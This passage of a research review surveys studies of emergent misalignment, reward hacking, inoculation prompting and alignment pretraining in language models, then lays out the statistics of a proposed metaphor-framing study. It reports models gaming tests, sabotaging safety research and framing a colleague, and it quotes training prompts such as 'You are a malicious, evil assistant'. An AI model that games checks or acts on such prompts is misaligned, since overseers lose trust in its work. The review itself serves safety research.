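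Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Inoculation Prompting* when they told models trained on the educational data, "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". So in some models the educational reason seems to limit where the misalignment appears rather than prevent it. Both papers are useful checks, but they share authors with the original study and so aren't fully independent.

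### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a coding exercise, for example, it might end the program before any tests run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that a system prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training prevented much of this other misbehaviour, although the models still hacked.

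Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and trained five models in each condition. One permissive prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose in models that learned to hack without the permissive prompt, while models that learned to hack with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

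Another attempt was inconclusive. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six different prompts, one run per prompt. The prompts ranged from telling the model not to hack to asking it to. The prompt that asked for hacking led to the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But the training caused little misalignment, which left little for any prompt to prevent, and Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions.

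Jose and Stastny also tested whether the permissive message would work if the model learned it before learning to hack. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as articles explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws, and trained the model on these first. The model accepted the message by ordinary measures, defending reward hacking when challenged and rating its own hacks more favourably.

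Yet it became more misaligned after learning to hack, not less. Four models trained on the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five hackers that had seen neither the documents nor a permissive prompt. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so complete separation in the observed direction gives

p = 1 / 126 ≈ 0.008,

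the smallest value that this comparison could produce. The difference remained (*p* = 0.016) when the researchers left out a test on which the documents alone had already increased misalignment.

The same message helped in the prompt but not in the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining. In a second experiment, they wrote documents that linked reward hacking to a new trait, a tendency to justify moral choices by their consequences. Learning to hack then made the model show that trait. Documents may be better at creating an association than at breaking one, but the researchers tested only one model and one training environment.

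### Naming the unwanted trait

The permissive prompt is an example of inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on data that includes an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from the unmodified data. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to use capitals but reliably answered in English once the instruction was gone. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

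The same method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the broad misalignment that came from training on insecure code, reward hacking or a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The method worked in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and a Qwen model.

That sentence doesn't excuse the behaviour in the data, so permission can't be the whole explanation. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one research team wrote that the method works by prompting the model to behave *worse* than the training data, so training doesn't have to make its behaviour worse. On this account, a harmless explanation, such as teaching a class, and a description of an evil assistant are both ways to make bad behaviour unsurprising.

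Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) separately had the same idea and adopted the name at Tan's suggestion, also titling their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested the method on four tasks, generally averaging at least five training runs. They also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, and tested whether this predicted how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

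| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong maths answers | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Writing abusive replies | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

The researchers included both relevant and irrelevant instructions, and the difference between the two partly explains these correlations. The measure can also miss prompts that work. None of the instructions made an untrained Qwen model hack its coding tests, yet all of them reduced hacking compared with a baseline that only added a safety instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with emergent misalignment, where inoculation prompts often fail to produce the bad behaviour before training, possibly because the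 models refuse.

The method also requires developers to know which behaviour they want to prevent. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

### Does the meaning matter, or just the words?

Any fixed sentence in the training prompts could act as a cue, so that the model learns to behave badly when the sentence is present and does so less in tests that leave it out. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even arbitrary fixed prompts can stop a trait from appearing when those prompts are absent. Researchers therefore need to compare an inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one.

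Tan and colleagues compared prompts in experiments with insecure code. One prompt said that the model's code often had a subtle error. A placebo had nearly the same wording but said only that users often asked for code. The first prompt prevented broad misalignment, while the placebo and a meaningless string of characters did not. Wichers and colleagues also found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much less well than relevant ones. In these experiments, the content of the prompt mattered more than its presence.

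In another experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the wording of a prompt the same but varied what the model had already learned about it. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on more German answers. When these came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Bob started answering in German too, but when they came with "You are Alice", Bob kept answering in Spanish. In a model that had skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop Bob from answering in German. That model had also never learned that Bob speaks Spanish, so the control is imperfect, but the results suggest that "You are Alice" worked because of what the model had learned about Alice.

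However, small changes of wording can matter even when the meaning barely changes. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts that mentioned malice prevented misalignment better than those that mentioned only being evil.

In one experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. Training on these lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. In this case, the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude the prompt expressed.

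The same is true of many prompts that bring the unwanted behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs, but repeating the sentence in the test brought the rate close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers.

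Results varied widely between seeds and prompts. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and the persona returned only with prompts very close to the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marked unsafe training text. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour.

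The meaning of a prompt can help determine whether inoculation works, while surface resemblance can determine when the behaviour returns. Because the behaviour can return, its absence on standard questions is not enough to show that a model's values have shifted.

Researchers have tried to make the cues narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a method that adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that may contain the bad behaviour, and pairs clean examples with neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions. Training a model on answers it wrote itself can also help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, 11.6% of its responses to the original inoculation prompt were misaligned if it had written the answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Similar and opposite prompts no longer caused any observed misalignment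 when the model was trained on its own answers.

### Stories about AI in pretraining

Before fine-tuning, models are also trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI might go wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether this text affects how a model predicts an AI assistant will act. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a choice. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

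The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents, with thousands of documents for each question. Others came from textbook material that did not appear in the documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
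| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to the new scenarios, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model for each condition. Their error bars cover changes in question format but not differences between training runs, so the 6-point rise could be due to chance, though the 36-point fall is much less likely to be.

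Some of the benefit remained after the models were all trained as assistants in the same way. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the positive documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third, the baseline, on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies differed in the expected order, though by less than the smaller models had. In more realistic tests, the difference between positive and negative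 documents mostly disappeared. Copies trained on either set scored at least as well as the baseline in chat, and neither set had a clear overall effect when the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI suggests that training on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily. The smaller models provide some support for this, because after training as an assistant, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. If this explanation is right, the subject of the documents can matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well.

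Documents can also have more specific effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

### Figures of speech and stated meaning

None of these experiments deliberately varied a figure of speech. The educational data changed the user's purpose, and the permissive prompts changed whether an act was allowed. Inoculation prompts described the assistant's behaviour, and the pretraining documents described what AI systems do and why. Some of these documents contained metaphors, such as a story about a well-behaved AI in which monitors "navigate the shadows of untrusted monitoring". But the researchers did not match the positive and negative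 documents for metaphor, so the results cannot show what effect the metaphors had.

Together, the findings suggest the hypothesis that training text affects behaviour more through the information it gives about intentions and permission than through its figures of speech. This would explain why the same insecure code has such different effects when a teacher asks for it, and why a placebo with similar wording fails. Similarly, in studies of people, framing a whole message around a concept had a larger average effect than changing metaphorical words. In both cases, the larger effects come from changes that can give the reader or the model different information.

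The comparison with people is limited, however, because the human studies mostly measured opinions after someone had read a text once, while the models were trained on thousands of examples before researchers counted their harmful answers. A Cohen's *d* of 0.22 and a fall in misalignment to near zero are also not on a common scale.

The effects can also run in opposite directions, since a metaphor frame is supposed to move readers towards what it suggests, while an inoculation prompt requests a trait and makes the model *less* likely to show it later. Tan and colleagues' explanation, that the prompt reduces the pressure on training to change the model, has no obvious counterpart in newspaper readers. A concept frame also need not mention permission, as when an election is covered as a game, which doesn't indicate whether cheating is acceptable.

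The studies of models also did not test whether a metaphor would work as well as a literal statement, which is the most relevant comparison. A placebo shows only that irrelevant words do little, and a metaphor is relevant. Metaphors can also express permission. Telling a model that a set of tests is "a lock to pick" implies that breaking in is the task. None of the experiments described here varies figurative language and stated permission separately in the same design, so they cannot show which has the larger effect.

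## What would a convincing test look like?

Metaphors in prompts and metaphors in training data need separate experiments, and each should start with a written claim that the results could contradict. For prompts, the claim might be that a particular model recommends punishment more often when the prompt describes a social problem as an enemy than when it uses the word "problem". For training, it might be that a model trained on articles full of enemy metaphors recommends punishment more often even when the question contains no metaphor. "Metaphors influence AI" is too vague to test because almost any change in a model's answers would support it.

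Both claims concern enemy metaphors in general. A sentence about truancy is one of many such metaphors the researchers could have written.

### Wordings are a sample

Suppose people read ten nouns faster than ten verbs. With enough readers the difference will be statistically significant, but these nouns may happen to be shorter, and ten other nouns might show no difference. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of allowing for variation among readers but treating the chosen words as the only ones of interest. In Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that ignored one source of variation produced at least ten times too many false positives in extreme cases, which would raise an intended false-positive rate of 5% to at least 50%.

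The same problem arises with any material researchers show people, such as the pictures in brain-imaging studies. One common remedy is to run two analyses, one allowing for variation among people and the other for variation among stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that this still produces more false positives than intended. A single analysis has to allow for both kinds of variation.

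The crime experiments used very few wordings. For their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky calculated that they needed 150 to 200 people per metaphor, but adding people could only make the estimated effect of those wordings more precise.

A well-known claim about language models had a similar problem. GSM-Symbolic took 100 school maths problems, rewrote each one 50 times with new names and numbers, reported that models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and treated the problems as a sample. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The rewritten problems also unintentionally tended to contain larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the significance in half of those eight cases. The other models may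 still have got slightly worse, since a non-significant drop can be real, but a consistent-looking set of averages was not enough to support the original conclusion.

### How many pairs?

A simple statistical model separates the effect of a metaphor from everything else that influences an answer:

outcome = frame + question + wording pair + frame-by-pair variation + noise

- *Frame* is the metaphor's average effect, which is what the claim is about.
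- *Question* is how strongly a question invites punitive answers, whatever the wording.
- *Wording pair* is the influence of everything the two texts in a pair share, such as an alarming set of truancy figures.
- *Frame-by-pair variation* is how far the metaphor's effect in one pair differs from its average effect.
- *Noise* is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

If the model answers the same question after both texts in a pair, subtracting one result from the other cancels the question and wording-pair terms. The average gap over all the pairs then has this standard error:

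SE = √((σ² + 2s²/R) / P)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the metaphor's effect across pairs, *s* is the standard deviation of single answers, *R* is the number of runs per text and *P* is the number of pairs. Extra runs reduce only the second term in the bracket, whereas extra pairs reduce both.

Suppose σ is 6 percentage points. When the model chooses between two options, *s* is at most 50 points, which gives the following results.

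| Wording pairs | Runs per text | Total answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 36,000 | 72,000 | 6.0 |
| 36 | 100 | 7,200 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 72,000 | 1.1 |
| 360 | 100 | 72,000 | 0.5 |

With one pair, the standard error never falls below 6, no matter how often the researcher samples the model, but with 36 pairs it approaches 6/√36 = 1.

Running a single pair more times can make a false conclusion more likely. Suppose enemy metaphors have no effect on average, but individual pairs still differ with the same σ of 6. A researcher who tests one pair and accounts only for noise between runs will find a significant difference about 13% of the time with 100 runs per text, 49% with 1,000 and 82% with 10,000. The difference between those two texts is usually real, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to enemy metaphors.

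For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed is roughly

pairs = (2.8 × σ / effect)²

Detecting an average effect of 3 points therefore takes (2.8 × 6 / 3)² ≈ 31.4, or about 32 pairs, if there are enough runs per text to make noise negligible. It takes 36 pairs with 1,000 runs per text and 75 with 100 runs. Detecting a shift of 1.6 points, which the human average for metaphorical words implies, would take about 110 pairs even without noise.

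The 6-point figure is invented, and finding the real one would take a pilot study. It doesn't seem too large, though, because under the bell-curve conversion used earlier, the true effects in the 91 human studies have a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points. Those studies, however, differed in much more than wording.

### The prompt study

The researchers would first draw topics at random from a list someone else had compiled, such as the agendas of town councils. If they picked the topics themselves, they might favour those where the metaphor seemed likely to work. They would leave out crime in Addison, because the models' training data may include the original results.

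For each topic, researchers would write several versions of a short report. The first would describe the problem as an enemy, the second as a disease, and the third just as a problem. Because "problem" sounds milder than either metaphor, a fourth version would use literal language that readers find as severe as the metaphors. Each version would also have a few paraphrases that keep its frame, so that "an enemy attacking our schools" might become "a foe laying siege to our classrooms". The paraphrases would show whether an effect depends on one phrase, and how much the model's answers vary when the frame stays the same.

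Paraphrases of a question don't count as new topics. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, with six paraphrases of each. He treated this as a sample of 30 rather than 180, because a model tends to answer paraphrases alike. Treating related questions as independent can make results look much too precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that for reading tests with several questions per passage, the correct standard error could be more than three times the usual one.

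Each topic needs a punitive and a preventive option, and the researchers must decide which is which before any model answers. A norming study would check that classification with current readers, and the researchers would drop any option as ambiguous as the neighbourhood watch. Readers would also say which option each metaphor suggests, which matters particularly for disease metaphors. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to match policies to metaphors, the answers were less clear-cut for "virus" than for "beast", perhaps because people also talk about fighting viruses.

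Researchers should ask the models the same norming questions in separate conversations. If a model can't tell which policy an enemy metaphor suggests, that would explain a null result. If it can, the main study will show whether it also acts on the suggestion.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but models often answer differently in free text, so the study should include free-text answers and actions too. For example, the model could use a budgeting tool to divide a school district's money between enforcement officers and mentors.

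Free-text answers have to be scored by a judge, usually another model, and the metaphor could affect the judge too. A plan to "defeat this enemy" may sound more punitive than the same plan in plain words. To check for this, researchers could give the judge identical recommendations with and without the metaphor. They could also compare a sample of its scores with those of people who don't know which prompt produced each answer.

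The number of judges a study needs is less clear. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the error variance in a safety benchmark. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items cannot remove error caused by disagreement between judges. In Kaplan's comparisons, however, the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability. He was measuring differences between two versions of a model, so a consistent bias in the judge largely cancelled out. A framing study also measures differences, but the bias does not cancel out if the judge reacts to the metaphor itself.

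Two checks would show whether the procedure works. In a null test, researchers compare two batches of answers to the same prompts, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations on the self-interest questions, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two, the number expected by chance. In a positive control, researchers include a change that ought to have an effect, such as a sentence in which the user openly asks for tougher penalties. If that makes no difference either, the test is probably too insensitive to detect a metaphor's effect.

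### Fixing the analysis, then using new pairs

A pilot with perhaps ten topics would reveal confusing texts and give an estimate of σ. The researchers would then preregister the study by publishing a dated plan that fixes the main comparison, the coding, the exclusions and the number of pairs. The main comparison here is "enemy" against "problem", and the plan should label comparisons that involve "disease" as secondary.

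The main test would use new topics that played no part in the pilot, because some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up their most striking result. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's study, training on harmful advice lowered the share of well-behaved answers about self-interest by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for the areas with the clearest shifts, and the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise, so the difference could be chance.

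Ideally another team would write the confirmatory texts and keep them private until the plan is public. A new evaluation programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, similarly withholds test data from developers, though the aim there is to keep it out of training data.

In a simple analysis, the researchers average each topic's results over the paraphrases and runs, then subtract the neutral result from the "enemy" result. An ordinary *t*-test on the gaps from all 36 topics automatically allows for frame-by-pair variation. A mixed model, which estimates all the terms in the equation together, can use the data more efficiently and handle several AI models at once. But without a term that lets the frame's effect differ between pairs, it treats the metaphor's effect as equal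 across pairs and can make the average look far too certain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends mixed models provided that researchers specify such terms correctly, which its own first attempt failed to do.

The plan should also say what would count as no meaningful effect. If the average gap is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1 point, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.1. The researchers could then rule out an average effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. Most null results with human readers were too imprecise to support such a claim.

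### The training study

To test whether metaphors in training data have a lasting effect, the researchers would write several thousand articles on half of the topics and keep the other half for testing. The articles would exist in four versions with the same facts and length:

- one with enemy metaphors
- one with disease metaphors
- one in neutral language
- one in neutral language that openly recommends punishment

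The last version is a positive control and a benchmark, since it shows how much a plain statement changes the model compared with a metaphor.

Researchers who write the versions from scratch don't need an unreliable detector to find and hide metaphors. Hu and colleagues preferred masking because a literal paraphrase may also change the meaning or tone. That concern is fair, but researchers can address it by having readers rate whether the versions are equally clear, severe and persuasive. The same approach could test Hu and colleagues' hypothesis about harmful medical advice. Researchers would write each harmful answer once with metaphors and once without, and keep only the pairs that doctors consider equally dangerous.

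Each condition needs several training runs with different seeds. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two conditions with *n* runs each is

SE = √(5²/n + 5²/n)

With one run per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 7 points. Five runs per condition reduce it to about 3, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points with 80% power. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 17 runs per condition. Kaplan's repeated runs suggest that the variation between runs is sometimes much smaller. In his main test, two models trained with different seeds on entirely harmful advice fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points.

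A convincing test would give each run a new selection of articles and metaphors as well as a new seed. The variation between runs would then also reflect the choice of wording, and the result would apply to more than one set of texts.

Misalignment can keep rising with longer training, so the plan should also specify when training will stop and include a comparison between models that have learned the articles equally well.

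After training, all the models would answer neutral questions about the topics in the articles, then about the topics they had not seen, and then about unrelated matters such as how to treat a colleague who makes a mistake. They would also do the budgeting task. If only the first set of answers changed, the models might have learned just an opinion about truancy. To see whether any wider shift lasts, the researchers would repeat the tests after further training on unrelated text.

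Researchers should also test the models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The table shows how much the share of well-behaved answers to the self-interest questions fell.

| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
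| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

A researcher who tested only with reasoning on would have concluded that the model resisted all but the most harmful datasets. Hu and colleagues trained with reasoning off and tested with it on, so their results may not show how the masks affected the same models without reasoning. Kaplan's table also shows why it helps to test several doses. If the shift grows steadily with the number of metaphors, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

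### What is easier with models, and what is harder

A model can read each version of a report in a separate conversation, starting from the same state each time, whereas a human reader would remember the first version while reading the second. Researchers can therefore compare a model with itself and repeat every question as often as they like. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much paired comparison and repetition help on a programming test with 164 problems. Two models normally need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant, but 2 to 4 points are enough when the analysis compares them problem by problem and averages over repeated answers.

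Miller advises against trying to remove noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. If a metaphor raises the chance of a punitive answer from 49% to 51%, a model at zero temperature may switch from never choosing punishment to always choosing it, and a 2-point effect will look like a complete reversal.

Researchers can also take measurements inside an open-weight model. In Kaplan's study, internal measurements linked to harmful traits rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, even when the answers given with reasoning turned on did not change. Such measurements can detect a change that a behavioural test misses, but they don't show that the change will ever affect a user.

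A convincing test also needs several independent models, because ten thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from ten thousand people. Independent models are hard to find, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive and not generalising them to other models. It also warns that models often give less varied answers than people do, which inflates standardised effect sizes. A Cohen's *d* of 0.5 in a model may therefore correspond to a smaller change in opinion than the same figure in people, so it is better to compare the changes in percentage points.

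Models also change, and Kaplan notes that companies update them without renaming them. Kaplan recounts a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same access point. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Researchers should therefore record the exact version and alternate between frames during the same session. Including an open-weight model allows others to repeat the test years later.

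### Which standards for which claim?

Official guidance on model evaluations now covers much of the statistics. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and asks evaluators to say which one they are estimating. Researchers running a framing study likewise have to choose whether to estimate a metaphor's effect in their own texts or its effect in general.

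*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, use power analysis and check automatic graders against human judgments. But it doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which include framing studies. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The two experiments described here would address these through controls, new topics and repeated runs, respectively.

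An exploratory paper doesn't have to meet every standard. A team with one model and a handful of texts can publish a surprising result if it states how many pairs and training runs it used, gives the margins of error, shares the materials and limits its conclusion to what it tested. A claim that two particular prompts produced different answers from one model needs only enough runs to support it. Somebody has to notice an effect before anyone can design a study to confirm it, and demanding 36 pairs at that stage would discourage useful work.

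The standard should be higher when a developer uses the result to decide whether a model is safe to release or which texts to remove from its training data. The test should then include a preregistered analysis, a confirmatory set, repeated training, tests of the model's actions, and ideally a replication by a team with no stake in the outcome. If the decision concerns one model, researchers need to test that model thoroughly in the form people will use, and surveying five others is less important. Missing a real danger may also be worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason to aim for 95% power. In the earlier example, that would require 52 pairs instead of 32.

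Weak evidence that a model has become dangerous can justify a delay or further tests, but it takes much stronger evidence to declare the model safe or to conclude that removing metaphors has fixed the problem.

Cost is a weak objection to using more prompts, because 36 pairs with 100 runs per text need a tenth as many answers as one pair with 36,000 and give a far more precise result. Messing's figures for the safety benchmark also support this. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cost nine times as much and cut the standard error by 49%. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5%. A small pilot can show when further spending would stop being worthwhile, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped data. The larger expense is the human work of writing and norming the texts, but other teams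 can reuse them.

Training takes more compute. The study above needs 20 training runs, with five seeds for each of four conditions. That is realistic for fine-tuning small models, and Kaplan, working as a sole author, trained more than 20. Pretraining a large model five times per condition may not be feasible. In that case, researchers can use smaller models to estimate how much runs vary and train the large one once per condition. They should then say that the large model's result could be due to chance, since each condition had only one run.
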